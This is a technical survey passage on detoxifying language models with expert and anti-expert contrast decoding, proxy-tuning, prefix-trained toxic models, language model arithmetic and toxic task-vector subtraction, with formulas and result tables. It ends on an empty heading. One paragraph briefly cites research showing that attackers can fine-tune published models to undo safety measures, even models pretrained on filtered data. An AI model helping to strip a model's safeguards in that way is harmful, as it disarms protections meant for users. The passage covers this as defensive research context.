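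$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.2, the expert gives it 0.05 and the anti-expert 0.4. The ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's is 0.05/0.4, or 0.125. With $\alpha$ at 2, the insult's weight is 0.2 × 0.125², or about 0.003. If we treat all the other words as one, their weight is 0.8 × (0.95/0.6)², or about 2.0. After rescaling, the insult's probability is about 0.002.

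The result depends heavily on how much the anti-expert has learned. The table changes only the anti-expert's probability for the insult.

| Anti-expert's probability | Ratio of expert to anti-expert | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.011 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.145 |

In the last row, the anti-expert has hardly learned toxicity, and the insult stays nearly as likely as before. But an anti-expert that assigns the insult only twice the probability that the expert does is enough to remove about three quarters of the insult's probability. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 would lower the insult's probability in the last row to about 0.035, but it would also amplify every accidental difference between the two fine-tuned models and reduce fluency somewhat.

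Accidental differences between the expert and the anti-expert are a problem even at ordinary strengths, especially for rare words. If the base model gives a nonsensical token a probability of 0.00001, and the expert's probability for it happens to be 100 times the anti-expert's, an $\alpha$ of 2 raises its weight to 0.1. Liu and colleagues therefore first cut the vocabulary to the tokens in the base model's 90% nucleus, and the other two models can reweight only those.

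This restriction prevents DExperts from avoiding a toxic word when the base model gives that word a very high probability. For example, an insult with a probability of 0.95 fills the nucleus by itself, so DExperts has no other word to choose. This might help explain why DExperts had so little effect in the tests by Saglam and Kalogerias, who sampled at the very low temperature of 0.1, but only if their program applied the temperature before cutting the vocabulary.

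An ordinary word can lead to toxic text. In one example from the DExperts study, the prompt is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", and the anti-expert gives more weight to "her" than to "his" as the next word. Here "her" leads towards violence, though no list of banned words would contain it.

### Results on harmless prompts

The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. For the expert and anti-expert, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of three sizes on comments from Jigsaw's Unintended Bias dataset. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it toxic, and as non-toxic if none did. This gave about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones. They then generated the usual 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with $\alpha$ set to 2.

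The toxicity probabilities in the table come from the Perspective API as it was in 2021, and the perplexities from the larger GPT2-XL.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 |
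| DExperts, small models | 0.118 | 38.2 |
| DExperts, medium models | 0.125 | 32.5 |
| DExperts, large models | 0.128 | 32.4 |

DExperts cut the toxicity probability by about three quarters. Its perplexity was much lower than GeDi's, and with the medium and large models the text was as varied as GPT-2's own. Small models with 124 million parameters reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity as much as large ones did, though the text was somewhat less fluent.

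The comparison with GeDi isn't perfectly controlled, because Liu and colleagues used the guide that GeDi's developers had released, which was trained on different data. In a separate experiment on steering sentiment, they retrained GeDi's guide on the same film reviews as their own models, and it did 1 to 2% worse than the released guide. The training data is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between the two methods, at least for sentiment.

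Running two extra models slows generation. A continuation took 0.09 seconds with GPT-2 Large alone, 0.19 with small expert models and 0.33 with large ones. GeDi took 0.28 seconds and PPLM about 25.

### Why the toxic model does more of the work

The non-toxic expert alone is a weak detoxifier. When Liu and colleagues simply generated text from it, the toxicity probability was 0.464, hardly better than GPT-2's 0.520. With the anti-expert alone it was 0.191. In that version, the base model takes the expert's place, and the formula becomes

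$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z_t - \alpha\, z_t^-\big)$$

This is likely because GPT-2's ordinary output is already mostly harmless. Training it on harmless comments teaches it how people write comments, but the examples of what to avoid are mostly in the toxic comments.

The two figures do exaggerate the imbalance, because Liu and colleagues sampled directly from the expert, whereas the formula doubled the contrast with the anti-expert. A fairer test would have moved the base model towards the expert with the same $\alpha$, but they did not report one.

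The sentiment experiment in DExperts suggests another reason why an anti-expert alone can work for detoxification. DExperts took prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2 Large's continuations were negative and tried to steer the model towards positive ones. With an expert trained on positive reviews and an anti-expert trained on negative ones, 36% of continuations were positive, compared with 4% with the anti-expert alone. Text that isn't negative can still be neutral, so steering towards positive text also requires a model of positive text. For detoxification, any text that isn't toxic is acceptable.

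The expert still helps a lot, because an anti-expert trained on toxic comments learns both how people write abuse and how they write comments. If the program subtracts only the anti-expert, it penalizes both. Suppose a harmless word is common in comments, and the expert and anti-expert each give it a probability of 0.04 while the base model gives it 0.01. With both models, the ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1 and the word keeps its weight. With the anti-expert alone, the ratio of base model to anti-expert is 0.01/0.04, and an $\alpha$ of 2 divides the word's weight by 16. This would explain why the anti-expert-only version had a perplexity of 52 and noticeably less varied text. Liu and colleagues also attribute the damage to a less effective contrast.

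### Human ratings, GPT-3 and replications

To check the API's toxicity scores, Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare DExperts with four other systems on 120 prompts. Three people judged each of the 240 pairs of continuations per comparison. In all four comparisons, they rated DExperts less toxic more often than the other system. They did so 10% more often in the comparison with plain GPT-2, and found the two equally fluent. The margin is modest because both models usually continue harmless prompts harmlessly, so raters often had little difference in toxicity to judge.

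DExperts needs only the base model's output, so it can steer a model whose weights are secret. Liu and colleagues used their GPT-2 experts to steer GPT-3 Ada, the smallest of the GPT-3 models OpenAI sold access to. OpenAI's interface showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but the toxicity probability still fell from 0.515 to 0.111. The anti-expert therefore doesn't have to be a copy of the model it steers.

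The absolute toxicity scores first reported for DExperts are out of date. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the old continuations of DExperts and its competitors with a newer version of the Perspective API. Most methods kept their relative positions, but further training on non-toxic text scored better than before, and UDDIA, a newer method, did worse relative to the others. In a follow-up, *Goodtriever*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) introduced their own method and reran DExperts in full. The new toxicity probabilities were 0.25 for GPT-2 Large, 0.06 for GeDi and 0.02 for DExperts. The ranking was the same as before, but GPT-2's measured toxicity had halved even though the model had not changed.

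Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) report the most recent replication in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They steered the smallest GPT-2 with the original expert and anti-expert and generated one continuation per prompt. Steering reduced the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.2% to zero, but 1.5% of the steered continuations were toxic on ToxiGen, whose prompts are subtler. Surana and colleagues attribute this to the anti-expert, which learned mainly from explicit abuse and so does little to suppress polite-sounding stereotypes.

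That explanation is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it. They report no unsteered result on ToxiGen, so the 1.5% could be a large reduction or a small one. The true rate may also be higher, because the Perspective API misses a lot of subtle hostility. Their claim that DExperts "works harder" on difficult prompts is wrong. Generation took 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen instead of 2.0, but they allowed continuations of up to 30 tokens instead of 20, and DExperts does the same amount of computation per token however hateful the prompt.

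### What 650 comments can teach

Toxic text can be hard to collect, particularly for a developer who wants to suppress an unusual kind of abuse. Liu and colleagues therefore tested how little data their method needs. They fine-tuned the large versions of both models on sets of different sizes, the smallest with 40,960 tokens for each model. The smallest toxic set held about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the full set, and fine-tuning took about three minutes on one GPU. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the pair trained on the smallest sets lowered average maximum toxicity from about 0.53 to roughly GeDi's level of 0.36. Larger sets lowered it further, to 0.31 with the full set.

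The anti-expert may have learned very little about toxicity from the 650 comments. It began as GPT-2 Large, which had already been pretrained on far more toxic text, around 340,000 documents by the earlier estimate. Three minutes of fine-tuning may simply have made it write, by default, the kind of text it could already write when a prompt called for it.

Several later results fit this explanation. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) made a toxic version of GPT-2 through a process it likens to self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output, and used it to re-rank the original model's candidate words. Lee and colleagues steered GPT-2 with a probe to generate the toxic half of their preference pairs. If GPT-2 can generate its own toxic training text, it must already have knowledge of toxic language.

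Evidence from newer models supports the same conclusion. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) built anti-experts from 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They then tested the anti-expert-only version on ToxiGen prompts about those topics and about disability, which the examples did not cover. The figures are toxicity probabilities from the classifier Detoxify.

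| Base model | Trained topics: before | Trained topics: after | Disability: before | Disability: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The method worked at least as well on disability as on the topics in the training examples. The anti-experts may have learned about contempt for disabled people in pretraining, and fine-tuning on other hatred brought it out. There is a simpler possibility, though, which is that people use much the same hostile words whatever group they are attacking. (The cost in fluency also varied a lot. Perplexity rose from 8.6 to 9.9 for LLaMA2 but from 10.7 to 28.7 for Falcon.)

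Goodtriever uses the DExperts formula but replaces the two fine-tuned models with two searchable stores of comments, one toxic and one non-toxic. For each new token, it finds the stored passages most similar to the text so far and counts which words came next. With full stores, the toxicity probability was 0.04, close to the 0.02 for DExperts, and perplexity was the same at about 27. The stores contain only comments, so most of the benefit of DExperts doesn't seem to require a second model whose pretraining included toxic web text.

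Two things weaken this as evidence about clean models. First, Goodtriever finds similar passages by comparing the activations of its base model, GPT-2, so the search could have benefited from what GPT-2 knew about toxicity. Second, with a store of only 10,000 toxic tokens, average maximum toxicity was 0.23 or 0.24, compared with 0.39 for GPT-2, but the output became much more repetitive, so some of the apparent detoxification may just be repetition. A later comparison in several languages, *From One to Many* (2024), notes that Goodtriever has fewer "priors" than DExperts about a language whose comments aren't yet in the store. An anti-expert still has what it learned in pretraining, which a store of comments lacks.

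### An anti-expert built from a clean model

Nobody appears to have taken a model pretrained on filtered text, fine-tuned it on a few hundred toxic comments, and used it as an anti-expert. Li and colleagues' experiment on pretraining with 4chan text would have suited such a test. They tested prompting, ITI, supervised fine-tuning and DPO on their models, but mention DExperts only as related work.

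*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) reports a test of DExperts on a base model that had already been trained further on non-toxic text. The toxicity probability was 14%, much lower than with the further training alone. We would expect this from the formula, because the knowledge of toxicity is in the anti-expert. But the base model had been trained on toxic text before its further training, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a clean anti-expert.

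The closest evidence on whether a model pretrained on filtered data can be made into an anti-expert comes from research on tampering, where an attacker fine-tunes a published model to undo its safety measures. A developer building an anti-expert does much the same thing for a good purpose. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data made models resistant to such fine-tuning. But models filtered for toxic or otherwise harmful text were not consistently more resistant than unfiltered ones. If filtering doesn't stop an attacker from making a model harmful, it probably doesn't stop a developer from making a usable anti-expert either. The comparison is loose, because many of these attacks aim to make a model comply with harmful requests rather than write insults.

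*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives a reason why toxicity might differ from specialist knowledge. Filtering out medicine removes many medical terms from a model's training data, but filtering out toxicity leaves most of the words that occur in toxic text, because they also appear in other contexts. For example, "stupid" appears in novels and "vermin" in articles about pest control. To become an anti-expert, the filtered model has to learn that people also use these words to attack each other, and a few hundred comments could plausibly teach it that for the most common insults. But 650 comments might not contain rare slurs and coded expressions even once. An anti-expert built from GPT-2 may have learned these in pretraining. With one built from a filtered model, the results for these terms would probably stay close to the last row of the first table.

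Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could take two models that differ only in the amount of toxic text in their pretraining, fine-tune each on between 650 and 160,000 toxic comments, and use each fine-tuned model to steer the same base model. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) did something similar to the fine-tuning step. It took OLMo 1B, whose pretraining text had been rigorously filtered for toxicity, and trained it further on toxic Reddit documents. It aimed to teach the model to understand such text without writing it, so it did not use a toxic version of the model for subtraction. *DETER* (2026) measures the effect of filtering medical text by counting how many tokens of such text a filtered model needs in fine-tuning before it predicts it as well as an unfiltered model does. The same count for toxic comments would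 show how much of the 650-comment result depends on GPT-2's pretraining.

In practice, a developer with a clean base model could avoid the problem by making the anti-expert from an old, unfiltered model that uses the same vocabulary. The full set of 160,000 toxic comments is public, and the GPT-3 experiment showed that the anti-expert can be a different model from the base. The developer would still be relying on toxic pretraining text, but in a small helper model instead of the one that generates the output.

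### Proxy-tuning and later uses

Three years after DExperts, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same formula to imitate the whole of a chat model's training. Meta had released its Llama 2 models both as base models and as chat models, which it had trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. To steer the base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the researchers added the logits of the 7-billion-parameter chat model and subtracted those of the 7-billion-parameter base model:

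$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(s_{\text{large base}} + s_{\text{small chat}} - s_{\text{small base}}\big)$$

Here $s$ stands for each model's logits. Liu, Han and colleagues still call the subtracted model an anti-expert, but it is the small model before chat training, not a model trained on toxic text. Subtracting its logits from the small chat model's isolates what chat training changed. The formula can also be read as the small chat model plus what larger-scale pretraining adds.

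| Model | Toxic on ToxiGen | Maths problems solved | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B base | 70.4% | 6.6% | 56.9% |
| 13B, proxy-tuned | 0.1% | 26.4% | 90.5% |
| 13B chat | 0.0% | 32.4% | 87.3% |
| 70B base | 67.4% | 9.6% | 60.0% |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 0.0% | 32.0% | 92.3% |
| 70B chat | 0.0% | 51.8% | 85.8% |

Averaged over five measures, proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13 billion parameters and 88% at 70 billion. The proxy-tuned models were more truthful than Meta's chat models, but the 70-billion-parameter version solved far fewer maths problems.

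The fall in toxicity from about 70% to zero isn't directly comparable with DExperts' smaller improvements, because the tests differ. ToxiGen's prompts here are lists of hateful statements, and a model passes if it doesn't continue the list. The base models usually added another hateful statement, while the proxy-tuned models declined and objected to the statements, as the small chat model would. Very little of this depends on the large base model's knowledge of toxicity, since the refusal comes from the small chat model.

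Proxy-tuning can also introduce behaviour that the base model would almost never produce on its own, because its formula leaves out the restriction to likely tokens. In another experiment, the small model had been trained to put four hash signs before the answer to a maths problem. After proxy-tuning, the large models did the same in more than 99.7% of cases, although they had not been trained on that format. A base model trained on no toxic text could presumably pick up refusals in the same way.

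Access to the large model can be very limited. OpenAI revealed only the five most likely tokens for GPT-3.5, so Liu, Han and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions about recent news. A small Llama model updated with news articles raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the Llama model scored only 37.2% by itself.

Researchers have since found many other ways to steer a large model with a small one. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) has a small, safety-trained model write only the opening of an answer, which a large base model then continues. Weak-to-strong search, which *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) places in the same line of work as DExperts, ranks candidate continuations by how much more likely they are under a small tuned model than under its untuned version. The same paper applies the idea to flow models, which don't generate text token by token.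 All these methods need the small models whenever the large one runs, which newer work tries to avoid by using the small pair only during training. *Allspark* (2026) describes several such methods from 2026, including one that adds the small pair's logit difference to a large model's logits and then trains the large model to imitate the result.

Lu and colleagues applied a similar idea to toxicity. They generated text with GPT2-XL while subtracting the outputs of a toxic copy of the model, then fine-tuned other models on that text. On prompts about disability, LLaMA2-7B's toxicity probability fell from 0.49 to 0.26, and its fluency didn't suffer. But its text became much less varied, and its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 41.7% to 36.3%. The fine-tuning text was almost free of toxicity, so this method reduced LLaMA2's toxicity without training it on more abusive text.

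Anti-experts can also help edit existing text. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) fine-tuned an expert and an anti-expert on the same Jigsaw comments and used them to revise toxic sentences. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) edits training data this way. A larger model rewrites toxic passages while the program lowers the scores of the words on which a small toxic model differs most from that model. A developer could then replace toxic passages in the corpus instead of deleting them.

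## Contrastive decoding and subtracting toxic weights

DExperts lowers the scores of words that a toxic model is likely to produce. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) does the same kind of subtraction with an ordinary small model, to improve large models' prose rather than to reduce toxicity. A model that always chooses the most likely continuation tends to repeat itself, while one that samples randomly can drift off the subject. Both faults are more common in small models, so the method favors words that are much more likely under the large model than under the small one.

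### A large model minus a small one

They call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. For each candidate token, the program computes

$$\text{score}(x_t) = \log p_{\text{expert}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

and then searches for a continuation with a high total score. In one example, the large model is inclined to repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which already appear in the text, and gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. The small model is even more inclined to repeat the place names, so "1961" gets the better score.

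Used alone, this score can favor nonsense. In the same example, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are tiny, but their ratio is so large that "NetMessage" scored higher than any sensible word. The score can also be too low for an obvious token. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the correct ending of "unicorn" scores close to zero, below worse continuations.

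Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility rule, which allows only the tokens in the set

$$\{\,x_t : p_{\text{expert}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \ge \alpha \max_w p_{\text{expert}}(w \mid x_{<t})\,\}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so a token must be at least a tenth as likely as the large model's most likely token. This rule excludes "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves only "orn". When they removed the rule, perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000, and MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

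With the rule, human readers preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. A bigger size gap between the two models generally helped, but the amateur has to make the same kinds of mistakes as the expert. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, was too crude and gave a MAUVE score of only 0.73.

A small model is not necessarily more toxic than a large one, though. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, measured toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts of 0.41 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.43 for the largest. If both models assign an insult the same probability, its score is zero, the same as for a neutral word they agree on. If only the large model has learned a rare slur, the contrast would favour it. The original method therefore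 provides no information about which words are toxic.

### The general contrast formula

Contrastive decoding becomes a detoxification method when a toxic model replaces the small one. Most of the variants fit one formula, in which every probability is conditional on the text so far:

$$\log P(x_t) = \log P_{\text{base}}(x_t) + \lambda\,\big[\log P_{+}(x_t) - \log P_{-}(x_t)\big] + \text{constant}$$

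The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The methods differ mainly in what they use for $P_+$ and $P_-$.

| Method | $P_+$ | $P_-$ | Source of the toxic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Large model | Small model | None |
| DExperts | Model trained on harmless comments | Model trained on toxic comments | Separate model |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | Base model | Model trained on toxic comments | Separate model |
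| DetoxiGen | Base model | Base model with a trained prefix | Trained prefix |
| PREADD | Base model | Base model with a toxic sentence in front | Prompt |

The original contrastive decoding has no separate base term, and DetoxiGen uses probabilities instead of their logarithms. Self-debiasing also gets its toxic term from a prompt, but it uses the difference between two probabilities instead of their ratio.

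Like the nucleus restriction in DExperts, the plausibility rule leaves no alternative to an insult whose probability is already close to 1.

### A toxic model made from a trained prefix

Fine-tuning a toxic copy of a very large model takes a lot of compute, and both models then have to stay in memory. Niu and colleagues' method, DetoxiGen, needs only one model. It puts 100 "virtual tokens", vectors that don't correspond to any words, in front of the text. Training adjusts only these vectors, which for GPT-2 Large means 128,000 numbers instead of 774 million. Niu and colleagues used the same 160,000 toxic Jigsaw comments as the DExperts study and needed no harmless ones.

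At each step, the program runs the model with and without the prefix and computes

$$P = P_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{toxic}})$$

The method considers only the tokens in the base model's 90% nucleus, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. It uses an $\alpha$ of 5, so the result is $6P_{\text{base}} - 5P_{\text{toxic}}$. A token that is at least 20% more likely with the prefix than without it therefore gets a probability of zero, however common or rare it is.

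Niu and colleagues report that DetoxiGen gives GPT-2 Large a toxicity probability of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.5, compared with 0.128 and 32.4 for DExperts. The toxicity comparison is unreliable because their figures for DExperts and unsteered GPT-2 Large are identical to those published in 2021. When they ran unsteered GPT-2 Large themselves on 1,000 other prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.40, compared with 0.52 in the 2021 results. The Perspective API had probably changed since then. Relative to its own baseline, DetoxiGen cut the toxicity probability by 71%, and DExperts cut it by 75%. DetoxiGen's advantage is that it reduces toxicity about as much with far fewer trained parameters and little loss of fluency.

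The prefix worked best on the model it was trained with. GPT2-XL had a toxicity probability of 0.124 with a prefix on GPT2-XL itself, but 0.230 when the toxic term came from the smallest GPT-2. In DExperts, by contrast, small experts detoxified GPT-2 Large as well as large ones did. Niu and colleagues suggest that two copies of the same model produce more compatible probabilities. The general formula suggests a more specific explanation based on model size. In DExperts, $P_+$ and $P_-$ come from models of the same size, so the effects of size largely cancel. When DetoxiGen subtracts a small toxic model from a large ordinary one, the difference reflects both toxicity and size, which the original contrastive decoding measures.

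Of the methods that train a toxic term, DetoxiGen probably relies most on what the base model already knows. It generates toxic text with the base model's own weights and trains only a prefix of 100 vectors, which has little room for new vocabulary. The prefix can bring out abuse that the model learned in pretraining, but if the model had never seen a slur, the prefix might not teach it much about how people use the word.

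### Language model arithmetic

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, developed a notation for combining any number of models, prompts and classifiers. In this notation PREADD, an earlier method, is $M - 0.6\,M_{\text{toxic}}$. Here $M$ stands for the base model's log-probabilities, and $M_{\text{toxic}}$ for the same model's after a sentence announcing that the conversation "perpetuates negative stereotypes, is threatening or sexually explicit and contains profane language". The program divides the result by the sum of the weights, in this case 0.4, which gives

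$$\frac{M - 0.6\,M_{\text{toxic}}}{0.4} = M + 1.5\,(M - M_{\text{toxic}})$$

This is the general formula with $\lambda$ at 1.5.

The notation comes from an optimization problem. Dekoninck and colleagues look for the distribution $P$ that minimizes a weighted sum of its distances from the component distributions $Q_i$. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the weights $\lambda_i$ have a positive sum, the solution is

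$$P \propto \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i \log Q_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}\right)$$

A negative weight pushes $P$ away from a component.

Simple subtraction changes the probability of every word, including words that have nothing to do with toxicity. To avoid this, Dekoninck and colleagues introduced a "union" operator, which takes the higher of two probabilities for each word. They then subtract the union of the toxic and ordinary distributions with a weight of 0.96. After division by the remaining 0.04, this becomes

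$$M - 24\,\max(0,\; M_{\text{toxic}} - M)$$

Words that are more likely under the toxic prompt lose much of their probability. The other words keep their probabilities relative to one another, as they do in self-debiasing. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies a word's probability before rescaling.

| Toxic probability relative to ordinary | PREADD, 0.6 | DetoxiGen, α = 5 | Union, 0.96 |
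|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 5% likelier | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 20% likelier | 0.76 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Twice as likely | 0.35 | 0 | Almost 0 |

The union can therefore use a very weak reaction to the toxic prompt. If an insult's probability rises only from 0.020 to 0.021, self-debiasing with $\lambda = 100$ lowers it to 0.018, while the union lowers it to about 0.006. This could help with a model that has only weakly associated the description with the insult. But the union reduces the probability of a harmless word just as much if it happens to rise by 5%.

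Dekoninck and colleagues had models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and scored the replies with the Perspective API. For the GPT-2 models, they used somewhat lower weights for PREADD and the union.

| Method | Llama-2-13B: toxicity | Llama-2-13B: perplexity | Pythia-12B: toxicity | Smallest GPT-2: toxicity | GPT2-XL: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.288 | 13.5 | 0.264 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
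| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.251 | 15.5 | 0.230 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| FUDGE | 0.234 | 14.7 | 0.212 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| PREADD | 0.208 | 12.7 | 0.183 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Union | 0.201 | 11.1 | 0.170 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Union and classifier | 0.172 | 11.4 | 0.148 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The union's lead over PREADD is small. For Llama-2-13B, GPT-4 judged both toxicity and relevance, and preferred the union's replies in 40% of cases and PREADD's in 38%. Adding a toxicity classifier to the formula brought a clearer gain. The union's replies had lower perplexity under the unsteered model than ordinary samples did, so they were more predictable but not necessarily better.

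On the smallest GPT-2, PREADD and the union barely reduced toxicity, and FUDGE, which reads the text with a separate classifier, did slightly better. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited ability to interpret the toxic prompt. Self-debiasing failed even on GPT2-XL, where it had worked well in the original study. Both the task and the description of toxicity differed from that study's, so methods that get their toxic term from a prompt seem to depend a lot on how well the prompt suits the model and the task.

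These methods don't have to double the running time. Dekoninck and colleagues let one part of the formula propose several tokens and then check them all against the full formula in a single run. For a formula with one extra prompted model, this reduced model runs per token from 2.00 to between 1.03 and 1.12.

### Contrast methods in 2025 and 2026

*Detoxification for LLM* uses a toxic model to steer the rewriting of training text, and its results show how much the contrast contributes. GPT2-XL's toxicity probability on ToxiGen was 0.54 for the groups that the training text covered. Fine-tuning it on hate speech that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had rewritten, following only a prompt, lowered this to 0.48. When a toxic Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters also steered the rewriting, it fell to 0.26. The full procedure, which samples rewrites at several temperatures and picks the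 best, reached 0.18. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 0.42, which is actually the score for UniDetox in its results table.)

Fluency fell considerably, with perplexity rising from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT2-XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 for LLaMA2-7B. LLaMA2-7B's output also became about half as varied. When a 7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, the 0.5-billion-parameter toxic model had almost no effect, which is consistent with the problem DetoxiGen had with models of different sizes. The experiments fine-tuned models already pretrained on ordinary web text, so they do not show what effect pretraining on a rewritten corpus would have.

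*DSCD* (2025) needs no separate toxic model because it takes the toxic side of the contrast from the model's own layers. For each token, it locates the layers most associated with toxicity and uses them to constrain the output, so it presumably needs a model that represents toxicity. It reports an average improvement of nearly 12% over competing methods, with the best fluency scores.

Toxicity scores for newer and older methods are hard to compare because the scoring API has changed. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) introduces LTLA, which uses a simple statistical model of sequences to anticipate how a text will continue. The paper reports a toxicity probability of 0.015 for LTLA, 0.128 for DExperts and 0.254 for unsteered GPT-2 Large. But the DExperts figure dates from 2021, when GPT-2 Large scored 0.520. The same table gives 0.360 for further training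 on non-toxic text, which, compared with the 0.254 baseline, would mean that such training makes GPT-2 more toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues reran DExperts with a newer version of the API, it scored 0.02, so LTLA's large lead is probably due to the change in the API.

### Subtracting the toxic weights

Most contrast methods need extra computation whenever the model writes. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, instead subtract toxicity from the model's weights once. They fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic text and take the difference between its weights and the original ones, which they call a task vector:

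$$\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} - \lambda\tau$$

The new model is the same size as the old one and runs just as fast. After the subtraction, the developer can delete the toxic copy.

It isn't obvious that subtracting millions of weights should make a model more polite. Lu and colleagues provide part of an explanation. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, then for any text $x$

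$$\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x) \approx \tau \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ describes how the text's log-probability responds to a small change in each weight. Moving the weights by $-\lambda\tau$ instead of $\tau$ has the opposite effect, multiplied by $\lambda$:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(x) \approx \log p_{\text{base}}(x) + \lambda\,\big[\log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)\big]$$

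This is the general contrast formula with the base model as $P_+$. For small changes, subtracting toxic weights is therefore almost the same as using DExperts with only an anti-expert. For larger changes, the approximation is no longer accurate, and weight subtraction has no plausibility rule to exclude unlikely tokens.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. They generated 1,000 texts from each model, all beginning "I don't care if this is controversial", and scored them with Detoxify. They set $\lambda$ to the largest value that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 0.5 points of the original model's. The table gives the percentage of toxic texts.

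| Model | Original | After toxic fine-tuning | Random vector | Toxic vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.7% | 62.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.3% | 54.5% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 57% | 4.8% | 0.8% |

In GPT-2 Large, subtraction removed five sixths of the toxic texts and raised perplexity only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments left more toxic texts (1.8%) and a higher perplexity (17.2). Training the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments removed all toxic texts but made the model unusable, raising perplexity above ten billion. In GPT-2 small, subtracting the toxic vector left only 7 fewer toxic texts per 1,000 than subtracting a random one, a difference that could easily be chance. Ilharco and colleagues also found that subtraction reduced toxicity on the most provocative prompts in RealToxicityPrompts but left a good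 deal of it.

Experiments with image classifiers suggest another limit. Subtraction removed more of an ability when fine-tuning had improved it more, so the method works less well if the model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly. A base model trained on filtered text would probably change a lot during toxic fine-tuning, but much of that change might be knowledge the base model never had, and there would be no reason to expect subtracting it to help.

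### What else the subtraction removes

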